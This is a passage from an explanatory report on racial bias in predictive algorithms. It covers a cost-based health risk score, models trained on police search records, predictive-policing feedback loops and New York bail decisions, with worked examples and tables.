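*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) shows that the pattern extends beyond one hospital, using a nationally representative survey of Americans. Among the 10% of patients with the highest spending, Black patients were in worse health than white patients, and models trained to predict high spending reproduced this difference.

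### Changing the label

To estimate how many Black patients the score kept out, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, although the paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of the patients "receiving additional help". Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black.

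A real algorithm would probably not reach 46.5 percent. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict, and nobody has those records in advance. It also brought in only Black patients from below the cut-off, although some white patients there must have been sicker than some of the patients above it.

A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, which differed only in their label, on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows how much of each outcome the top 3 percent of patients accounted for.

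| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. With the same number of places, the patients selected also had about 40 percent more illness.

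The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. This was a test on past data, and they planned to develop a better predictor for a later version of the product.

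Removing inputs can also help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares a simple and a complex model on the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released with their study. At every programme size, the model with fewer risk factors identified more high-need patients. The three-patient example shows how this can happen. A model that uses only the number of conditions predicts the average cost for each number, which is $10,400 for A and B and $9,000 for C. It predicts spending less accurately than the original model, but A and B, the two sickest patients, get the places.

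This qualifies a claim in a later handbook by Obermeyer and co-authors, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. The handbook advises developers to focus on the target because an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy "will be biased regardless of the input variables you include". Even if the choice of inputs doesn't remove the bias, it can change how much harm the bias does.

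A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, because the records include only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that a model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimated the risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The repaired score may therefore still rank some undiagnosed patients too low, and the original gap may have been larger than one condition. Developers often have no unbiased label to switch to, and a later section considers the argument that biased labels are still worth using.

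### What the patients lost

Welfare is lost here because healthier people get places while sicker people go without. To measure the loss, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated filling the programme's actual number of places, which covered 1.3 percent of their observations. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs would reach 4.7 percent of all active chronic conditions, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would reach 7.6 percent. The second method would also raise the Black share of chosen patients from 17.2 to 29.2 percent.

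The patients who actually enrolled had only 3.3 percent of the conditions. But eligibility rules also affected enrolment, for example by excluding people in nursing homes, so the score does not explain the whole shortfall.

Doctors did little to correct the score. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the rates it actually used, 18.3 percent of those enrolled would have been Black, compared with the 19.2 percent who actually were. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they report a P value of 0.83 for the difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

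The study measures how ill people were, not the health they gained or lost, which the welfare formula in the first section would count. It rests on the hospitals' assumption that the sickest gain most. If a patient's gain is proportional to their number of conditions, choosing A and C instead of A and B loses one-eighth of the possible benefit. If the programme helps moderately ill people more than very ill people, the loss could be smaller or even become a gain.

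One of the study's checks suggests that the programme may have had a modest effect on health within a year. Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' test results as evidence about the score, so they had to show that the programme itself had not changed those results much. They ruled out a large effect in the same year. Benefits that took longer, or that these tests did not capture, could still have been substantial.

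### Whether cost was the real goal

If the buyer cares about spending, cost is the right label and this score had little racial bias. Obermeyer and colleagues accept part of this argument. They call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) also notes that some developers predict cost because they want to reduce total spending. It adds that these developers can build a correction for health disparities into the quantity the model optimises.

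But the programme may not be able to reduce an expensive patient's costs. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that send people to hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. The relevant label for saving money is therefore avoidable cost. The model trained on that label identified 21.5 percent of avoidable spending, compared with 18.7 percent for the total-cost model, and its top group was 21.0 percent Black instead of 14.1 percent. So even a buyer interested only in savings had a reason to change the label, and changing it would have closed more than half of the gap in Black share between the total-cost and illness models.

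Closing the rest of the gap means giving up some avoidable savings to reach sicker patients, and whether to do that depends on what the programme is for. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, which makes it harder to defend the cost label by saying that the aim was always to save money. In the 2025 *Annual Review of Public Health*, Coots and colleagues argue for judging health algorithms by their consequences for both health and money, instead of by their inputs or by equal rates across groups. The buyer must then state how much each outcome is worth.

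### What American rules require

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* lists risk prediction and healthcare operations among the uses the rule covers, so it seems to apply to scores for care management. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

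According to the law firm summary *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, hospitals and insurers that have reason to believe a tool uses a variable such as race, or that should know it could discriminate, should consult public sources or the developer. They must make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk, but HHS declined to prescribe particular steps. A hospital that looked only for race among the inputs would have missed the problem with the cost-based score. But since 2019, published evidence has given hospitals good reason to question any score trained on spending.

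In July 2026, HHS weakened another civil rights rule by ending liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for "disparate impact", meaning practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, and LeadingAge points out that the change applies only to Title VI. Still, a score that leaves out race and was trained on cost for ordinary business reasons is a clear example of a discriminatory effect without apparent intent.

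Since January 2025, certified health record software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including what data it learned from and how the developer validated it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that HHS will drop this requirement on 28 December 2026, along with developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. HHS argued that clinicians rarely read the disclosures and that compliance costs discouraged investment. Some commenters on the proposal replied that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee the tools. HHS had designed the 2024 discrimination rule to work alongside these disclosures. Hospitals that want the same information will then have to require it in their contracts.

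## Police searches and patrols

The health score had a label for every patient, but police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if an officer searches that person. *Bias In, Bias Out?* shows that the effect of officers' prejudice on a model trained on these records depends on what the model is trained to predict. Greater prejudice leads a model that predicts contraband from past searches to treat Black pedestrians better, but it leads a model that predicts the search itself, or that counts everyone who wasn't searched as innocent, to treat them worse. Software that directs patrols tends to make the same mistake as a model that counts unsearched people as innocent, because it learns from recorded crime, and few crimes are recorded where there are no police.

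### A lower bar for Black pedestrians

In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer knows three things about a pedestrian. *X* stands for characteristics that end up in the file, such as age, sex, time and place. *R* is race, 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white. *U* is whatever the officer notices but nobody writes down, such as nervous behaviour. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, and each search costs *c*. A prejudiced officer also gets a private benefit τ (tau) from searching a Black pedestrian. The officer therefore searches whenever

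E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

*Y* is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not, so the left-hand side is the probability of contraband given everything the officer knows. The threshold is *c* for white pedestrians and is lowered to *c* − τ for Black pedestrians. In the model, τ represents a taste for discrimination, but it could equally represent a misperception.

A developer then gets the records of completed searches, which contain *X*, *R* and *Y* but not *U*, and trains a model to predict *Y* from *X* and *R*. Rambachan and Roth prove that as τ rises, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians with any given *X* falls or stays the same, while predictions for white pedestrians do not change. If the force then searches everyone with a predicted risk above a fixed cut-off, it searches fewer Black pedestrians the more prejudiced its officers used to be.

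This happens because officers pick out people who look suspicious. The people they search are riskier than others with the same recorded characteristics, so a model trained on those searches generally overestimates risk. Prejudiced officers are less selective with Black pedestrians and search many who gave little cause for suspicion. The searches that find nothing lower the average risk the model learns for the group. In the extreme case, officers search every Black pedestrian and the model learns the group's true average.

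The proof is short. Take people with the same *X* and *R*, let μ be their average risk, and write each person's risk as μ + *u*, where *u* is what the unrecorded information adds or takes away. The officer searches when *u* is at least *c* − τ*R* − μ. The average risk among the people searched is then

μ + E[u | u ≥ c − τR − μ]

Raising τ lowers the threshold for Black pedestrians. Anyone newly above it has a lower *u* than everyone who was already above it, so the average cannot rise. For white pedestrians, *R* is 0, so τ does not affect the threshold.

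The argument depends on the unrecorded information, *u*. If *u* were zero for everybody, all people with the same file would have the same risk, and the officers' bar would not affect what the model learned about them.

### Two ways to carry the bias over

The result changes if the developer trains on the whole population instead of only the people searched. One option is to predict the officer's decision to search, as the St George's program did with its selectors' decisions and many hiring systems do. An officer prejudiced against a group needs less suspicion to search its members. This can only add searches, so the group's predicted chance of a search rises with prejudice.

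Another option is to predict whether an officer searched the person *and* found something, which treats everyone else as innocent. Searching people on weaker suspicion can only add discoveries, so this prediction goes up too. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the same mistake in medicine, where a dataset may label patients who never had a test as healthy. If doctors test one group less, its members look healthier in the data than they are.

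Suppose 100 Black pedestrians have identical files. Half have a risk of 0.1 and half a risk of 0.3, a difference that officers can see but the files don't record. If officers search anyone whose risk is at least 0.2, they search only the riskier half. If the threshold is 0.1, they search everyone. The true average risk is 0.2 in both cases.

| What the model predicts | Bar of 0.2 | Bar of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
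| Contraband, among people searched | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Being searched | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Contraband, counting unsearched people as innocent | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Suppose there are also 100 white pedestrians with the same risks, and officers use a search threshold of 0.2 for them and 0.1 for Black pedestrians. A model trained on the searches would estimate a risk of 0.3 for white pedestrians and 0.2 for Black pedestrians. Using the model with a cut-off of 0.25 would mean searching all the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones, although the two groups have identical risks. Predictions that are more favourable to Black pedestrians are therefore not necessarily accurate or fair.

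If the developer counts unsearched people as innocent, white pedestrians get a risk of 0.15 and Black pedestrians 0.20. The figure for Black pedestrians is correct, but the ranking is unfair because officers never found the contraband carried by white pedestrians they did not search.

Prejudice does harm in this example even before anyone builds a model. Suppose each search counts as a loss of 0.2 finds. Searching the riskier half of a group yields 15 finds from 50 searches, for a net value of 15 − 10 = 5. Searching the whole group yields 20 finds from 100 searches, for a net value of 20 − 20 = 0. The 50 extra searches find contraband on 5 people and subject 45 innocent people to a search, a harm the officer's calculation doesn't include.

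Bias reversal does not recover this loss. The model cannot distinguish the two halves of either group, so searching all the white pedestrians and no Black ones produces a net value of zero. The prejudiced officers produced a net value of 5, all from white pedestrians. Replacing their decisions with the model's spares 100 Black pedestrians a search but subjects 50 more white pedestrians to one, and the force loses the benefit of its officers' ability to spot suspicious behaviour.

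### The New York simulation

Rambachan and Roth illustrated their results with records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme for 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They used stops in which officers had searched a Black or non-Hispanic white person, so they knew what each search had found.

They split these searches at random into two parts. They trained a model on one part to predict contraband from the full record, including the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the other part, they used the model's predictions in place of an officer's judgement, treating people as unsearched if their predicted risk fell below a threshold set for their race. They always kept half of the searches, but varied the two thresholds so that Black people made up between 80 and 95 percent of those kept.

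Finally, they hid the stated reasons, trained new models on what remained, and measured the fraction of Black people ranked in the riskier half. As the simulated prejudice increased, this fraction fell for the model that predicted contraband among the remaining searches, but rose for the model that predicted whether someone would be searched and for the one that treated unsearched people as innocent.

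The simulation assumes that officers follow the threshold rule, so it cannot show that real officers do. It shows that results proved for a perfect predictor with unlimited data also hold for logistic regression on a real dataset. The reversal in the simulation also has a cause that is not in the theorem. Because the number of searches is fixed, lowering the threshold for searching Black people raises the threshold for searching white people, which makes the white people in the training data look riskier.

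The reversal depends heavily on the decision to hide the stated reasons. If the inputs include those reasons, as in Kallus and Zhou's model of stops under the same programme, there may be no bias left to reverse. A developer could therefore create or remove the reversal by deleting or keeping a few columns of the database.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem assumes that officers honestly record what each search finds. If they plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones, the labels themselves are biased, and the model can inherit that bias. The theorem also assumes that the developer doesn't try to correct for how officers chose whom to search. A successful correction would remove the reversal and the other distortions.

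In the main result, the algorithm uses race as an input, which may be illegal in practice. If race is excluded, the result is the same only when the other characteristics reveal race perfectly. Otherwise the benefit can go to the wrong group. Suppose neighbourhood is the only recorded characteristic, and prejudiced officers make their extra searches of Black people in a neighbourhood where almost everyone is white. Those fruitless searches lower the neighbourhood's predicted risk, which benefits white people most.

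Rambachan and Roth show that the results hold even when officers make random errors in their assessments, under a condition on how the errors are distributed. They leave open how stereotypes, which distort judgements systematically, would affect the results.

The same theorem covers hiring and the earlier example of a prejudiced loan officer, but in those cases more prejudice makes the model overrate the targeted group by more. In searches, more prejudice brings the predictions for Black pedestrians closer to the truth, because those searched become more representative of the group. The logic also disadvantages groups that decision-makers favoured. If officers were lenient towards a group and searched only its most suspicious members, a model trained on those searches would overestimate the group's risk.

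Findings differ on whether real officers set a lower bar for Black people. In 2013 a federal court ruled that New York's police had carried out stops with racial animus and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018). *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program* (Coviello and Persico, 2013) found no bias against Black people relative to white people, because stops of white people were less productive.

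Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, explain why success rates alone can mislead. The average success rate depends on both the bar for searching someone and how far people's risks lie above it. Gaebler and Goel therefore infer a lower bar for a group only if officers search its members more often *and* find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. They prove that this inference is correct if, roughly, risk is equally hard to judge in both groups. Applied to 2.8 million stops in California in 2022, the test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 of 56 police agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. The test is inconclusive when officers stop a group more often and those stops are also more productive, so Coviello and Persico's finding about productivity cannot settle whether police discriminate.

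Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or prejudice*, found a lower threshold for stopping minorities in New York. They also estimated that making only the 6 percent of stops most likely to produce a weapon would have recovered the majority of the weapons and reduced the racial disparities in who was stopped. Using police records this way improves on the decisions of the officers who produced them, even though the records come from a programme with a history of discrimination.

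### Recorded crime

Patrol software predicts where crime will happen rather than who is carrying contraband. Its training data include only recorded crimes, so it treats unrecorded crimes as if they never happened. This is the same error as treating unsearched people as innocent. The more heavily a force has policed a neighbourhood, the more crime its records show there, and the more patrols the software recommends.

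PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. For each small area it estimates the rate of crime at time *t* as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is now a background rate for the area and the sum runs over past recorded crimes at times *tᵢ*. Each crime raises the predicted rate, by an amount that depends on θ, and the effect fades at speed ω. Officers go to the areas with the highest predictions. PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

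In the *Significance* magazine article *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

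Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in each group. They then assumed that police find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and fed those extra crimes back into it. The algorithm assigned an increasingly high probability to crime being concentrated in the areas it had already chosen.

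This simulation shows what the algorithm could do with one kind of data. It did not use predictions that PredPol had made for a real police force, as The Markup (2021) notes. Drug crime is also an extreme case, since it seldom has a victim who calls the police. Some critics objected that PredPol trains on crime reports instead of arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified its description of them.

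### How patrols run away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback with a model in which an urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each of two districts. Every day the force draws a ball, sends its officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour.

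When both districts have the same crime rate, the force never learns that they are alike. The share of patrols each receives settles at a random level, with odds that depend only on the balls the urn starts with. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. When the rates differ, however slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are 11 and 10 percent.

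An invented example shows how this happens. A patrol discovers a crime 20 percent of the time in district A and 30 percent of the time in district B, so B has 60 percent of the crime. Each district starts with 10 records. In each round, the force divides 100 patrols between the districts in proportion to their records and finds the expected number of crimes. The figures are rounded.

| Round | Patrols, A / B | Crimes found, A / B | Records afterwards, A / B |
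|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 15 | 20 / 25 |
| 2 | 44 / 56 | 9 / 17 | 29 / 42 |
| 3 | 41 / 59 | 8 / 18 | 37 / 59 |
| 4 | 38 / 62 | 8 / 18 | 45 / 78 |
| 11 | 30 / 70 | 6 / 21 | 91 / 219 |

By round 4, B's share of patrols exceeds its 60 percent share of crime, and it keeps rising towards 100 percent. B gains records both because it has more crime and because it has more patrols to find it, and the software cannot separate these two causes.

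Ensign and colleagues propose to throw some records away. If 70 percent of patrols go to B, the force should discard 70 percent of the crimes that officers discover there, and 30 percent of those they discover in A. In general, if *p* is B's share of patrols, the numbers of records the force keeps are proportional to

A: (1 − p) × 0.2 × p

B: p × 0.3 × (1 − p)

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears in both lines, so the new records always match the true crime ratio of 2 to 3. In the example, B's share of patrols rises to 58.6 percent by round 11 and approaches 60 percent. A force could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from areas that received more patrols, as survey researchers do with groups they sample more heavily.

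The correction works because it accounts for how intensively the police looked for crime. The model in the trust game did this without a correction because it estimated how often partners reciprocated when it tried them, so retraining could reduce its bias.

Crimes that residents report do not depend on where officers are, so they weaken the feedback. In the example, if reports match true crime and count as much as discoveries, B gets 64.6 percent of patrols in the long run, according to the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper. That is much closer to the correct 60 percent than 100 percent is, but still too high. For this case, the researchers modify their correction to thin out only the discovered crimes.

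Both corrections assume that the records reflect true crime rates after adjusting for patrols. If officers make arrests in one district for conduct they overlook in another, discarding records in proportion to patrols will not help. Victims' reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of crime in Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report less.

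### What misdirected patrols cost

Ensign and colleagues applied the urn model to the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. If an area's share of police should equal its share of crime, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, based on estimated drug use. When the model used only crimes that police discovered, that area ended up with 100 percent, so 43.3 percent of patrols were in the wrong place. In a simulated year, the allocations from PredPol's own algorithm varied widely between runs. With the correction, they fluctuated around the right level.

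That standard is questionable. Ensign and colleagues justify it by imagining a force just large enough to stop all crime. But in their model, a patrol finds crime at the same rate no matter how many other patrols are in the district, so sending every patrol to the worst district finds the most crimes. In the invented example, 100 patrols find 30 crimes if they all go to B, and only 26 if the force splits them 40/60. The runaway loop therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the number of crimes found. But it leaves A's residents with no protection and subjects B's residents to every stop and arrest. If each extra patrol on the same streets finds fewer crimes than the last, as seems likely, the loop also makes the force less efficient.

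The loss in efficiency is clearer if past policing has produced more records in the district with less crime. Suppose that district, A, starts with 90 records and B starts with 10. The first 100 patrols then find only 21 crimes. If every round goes as expected, B's records take about 600 rounds to catch up with A's, compared with fewer than 40 with the correction. The feedback would eventually favour B, but a police force might first spend decades patrolling mostly A.

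Heavy policing also harms people directly. Lum and Isaac cite evidence linking police scrutiny to worse mental and physical health, and note that each additional contact is an opportunity for police violence. In *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues used a cost-benefit analysis and found that stops in Nashville and New York fell disproportionately on communities of colour without achieving their stated public-safety goals.

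But well-directed patrols can prevent crime. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's database of programme evaluations, a randomised trial in Los Angeles compared patrols guided by an aftershock model with patrols guided by human analysts. The model's patrols reduced crime by 7.4 percent on average for every 1,000 minutes of patrol time, relative to the analysts' patrols. A full account of welfare would weigh such gains against the burden on the people policed, but none of the feedback simulations includes this comparison.

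### Tests with city data

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, beginning in January 2019. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two traditional hotspot maps, which show where past crimes were densest. One map used crimes from the previous month and the other used crimes from at least a year. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assault), and whether residents reported any crimes, which gave eight scenarios. In each, the algorithms learned from the crimes that simulated officers detected and any that residents reported.

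PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In six scenarios, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police relative to crime. But its patrols became more unequal across neighbourhoods in all eight, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-history map. By the last day, the long-history map was the most accurate in six scenarios. The benchmark matters again here because the older method PredPol would replace also had a feedback problem and did worse on average over the period.

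The direction of the bias depended on the crimes in the data. PredPol moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it was trained on all crimes. The Oakland result therefore does not necessarily hold for other cities and offences.

This study treats the crimes in Baltimore's database as all the crimes that occurred, so it can measure the bias that feedback adds but not the bias already in the records, which was Lum and Isaac's main concern. It also assumes that every crime is equally likely to be reported and that patrols do not deter crime.

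Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, used Baltimore records from 2017 to 2019 and Chicago records from 2022. They trained a generative model to place 60 patrols in a pattern that imitates past crime. They then compared the rates at which police would detect crimes against or by Black and white residents, assigning race based on the neighbourhood's racial make-up.

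In Baltimore the average ratio of Black to white detection rates was 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019. In Chicago it was 0.22.

The 2019 figure is so large because the white detection rate was close to zero in most months. The average difference between the two rates that year was only 1.6 percentage points. When Barman and Barman varied the settings of the 2019 simulation, the run with the standard 60 officers gave a ratio of 0.08. Results this unstable are weak evidence of the size of the bias in either city. The ratios varied much less, from 0.61 to 1.22, when detection depended on residents' reports instead of patrols, which fits Ensign and colleagues' finding that reports lessen the problem.

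Barman and Barman also tried to repair the training data by replacing 30 percent of the records with synthetic ones drawn equally from each racial group. Before the change, simulated patrols detected 3.4 percent of crimes in the Black group and 6.7 percent in the white group. Afterwards they detected 4.9 and 1.6 percent, so the disparity reversed but stayed the same size. Unlike Ensign and colleagues' method, balancing the records by race does not correct for where the police had looked.

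Evidence from real deployments is more limited. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by PredPol's founders, found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests between patrols directed by the algorithm and those directed by analysts in the Los Angeles experiments. But the analysts may have had the same biases as the algorithm, and Semsar and colleagues note that the study did not examine the effect of feedback over long periods.

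The Markup obtained arrest records from 11 places that had used PredPol. Arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime at the time. The runaway loop requires predictions to lead to more recorded crime, but in these places they apparently did not lead to more arrests. Officers may have ignored the predictions, or patrolled as instructed without making more arrests.

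## Bail decisions in New York City

Bail records have the same gap as search records, since nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But a New York defendant appears before whichever judge is on duty, and some judges release far more people than others. Economists have used these differences to estimate the missing outcomes. Their work on cases from 2008 to 2013 suggests that an algorithm could have made much better decisions than the judges. It also suggests that an algorithm with no information about race would have discriminated against Black defendants.

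A bail hearing usually lasts a few minutes. The judge sees the charge and the criminal record, and can release the defendant on a promise to return, set cash bail or order detention. Defendants who cannot pay their bail also stay in jail. The law directs judges to release most people while limiting pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

### What lenient judges make visible

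Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* how much machine learning could improve on these decisions. Cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. This allows a comparison using only known outcomes.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 27 of them commit misconduct. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 22 of them commit misconduct. An algorithm then jails the ten of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants with the highest predicted risk. If seven of those ten are among the 27, 80 people remain free and 20 of them commit misconduct, two fewer than under the strict judge. The records show what all ten did, because the lenient judge released them.

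This comparison covers only policies that jail more people than the lenient judge did. A complete change of policy would also release some people whom that judge jailed. Simulations of such a change are less certain because researchers must estimate what those people would have done. In one such simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Their measure of crime includes missed court dates.

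Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm's gains over judges included reductions in every category of crime, violent crime among them, and were compatible with smaller racial disparities. They checked these outcomes because judges might look worse than the algorithm only because they care about something it does not predict, such as violent crime or racial inequity.

Other research supports the idea that the city's judges misjudge risk. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) note that people in general find this type of prediction very difficult, and that even experienced judges find it hard. Rambachan later estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

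### Comparing people with the same potential for misconduct

An algorithm can produce smaller disparities and still treat comparable people differently. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, consider defendants comparable when they have the same potential for misconduct if released. Under this definition, an algorithm discriminates against Black defendants if it recommends releasing them less often than comparable white defendants.

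They built the same type of algorithm as Kleinberg and colleagues, a set of boosted decision trees similar to the model in the trust game. They trained it on released defendants, using the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They applied a single cut-off to everyone, set so that the algorithm recommended release for 73 percent of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

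The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points, or 11 percent, more often than for Black defendants with the same potential. This difference accounted for 77 percent of the observed racial gap in its recommendations. In the published version, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), the difference was 7.9 points out of a gap of 10.4, or 76 percent.

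The measure is a weighted average of two gaps:

D = (1 − m) × (S_w − S_b) + m × (R_w − R_b)

Here *m* is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. *S* is the rate at which the algorithm recommends release for defendants who would not commit misconduct, and *R* is the rate for those who would. The letters *w* and *b* denote white and Black defendants. The table reconstructs these rates from the estimates in the 2021 version, assuming that 52 percent of defendants were Black, as in a later sample of the same court data.

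| | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% | |
| Recommended for release, among those who would not | 85.4% | 82.9% | 2.5 points |
| Recommended for release, among those who would | 65.3% | 48.9% | 16.4 points |

About 39 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct, so D is 0.61 × 2.5 + 0.39 × 16.4, or 7.9 points. Most of this comes from mistaken leniency. Among defendants who would go on to miss court or face a new arrest, the algorithm was much more likely to recommend release if the defendant was white. Only this 16.4-point gap was statistically significant. An auditor who tested for equal opportunity could have missed the discrimination, because that test looks only at defendants who would not commit misconduct.

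The algorithm also predicted misconduct more accurately for Black defendants than for white defendants. Its release rates for those who would and would not commit misconduct differed by 34 percentage points among Black defendants and 20 points among white defendants. Some of what the definition counts as discrimination is therefore the algorithm's greater accuracy for Black defendants.

The 8 points do not measure how much past discrimination the algorithm inherited. When groups have different rates of misconduct, even accurate, calibrated scores usually produce unequal error rates (see the first section). Arnold and colleagues count the resulting gap as discrimination whether it comes from prejudice in the records or from statistical discrimination based on correct beliefs.

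*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) compares people who are alike in misconduct, the outcome that could justify unequal treatment in bail. This approach is partly based on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The US Supreme Court found the requirement illegal, whatever the company had intended, because it excluded many Black employees and had little to do with their productivity. Arnold and colleagues add that a racial gap in treatment between such people would probably be necessary to win a disparate impact case but might not be sufficient.

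The definition also relies on recorded misconduct, which includes new arrests and so depends partly on the police. If officers arrest released Black defendants for conduct they overlook in white ones, some defendants with the same potential for recorded misconduct behave differently. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing may contribute to the difference in misconduct rates, but they hold it fixed to isolate the effect of the release decision.

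### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

Calculating D requires knowing how often defendants of each race would commit misconduct if released, including those who stayed in jail. Arnold and colleagues imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases practically everyone. Because judges get their cases almost at random, the misconduct rate among the people this judge released would be the rate for all defendants.

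No such judge exists, but some release 85 percent or more of their defendants. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. For example, if judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants have misconduct rates of 26, 29 and 32 percent among those released, a straight line reaches 35 percent at full release. This method produced the 34.6 and 43.6 percent in the first row of the table, using data from 595,186 cases and 268 judges.

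They then repeated the procedure for the share of defendants who would both be released by the algorithm and commit misconduct. This was 22.6 percent for white defendants and 21.3 percent for Black defendants. Dividing 22.6 by 34.6 gives the 65.3 percent in the last row.

The method does not need to explain how judges decide, but it relies on three assumptions. Within a given court and period, cases must be randomly assigned to judges. Judges must affect misconduct only through the release decision. And the trend must continue up to a release rate of 100 percent, where there are no judges to check it against.

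In this case, ignoring the jailed defendants would have made only a modest difference. The gap was 1.2 points smaller when measured only among people the judges had released.

### The judges by the same measure

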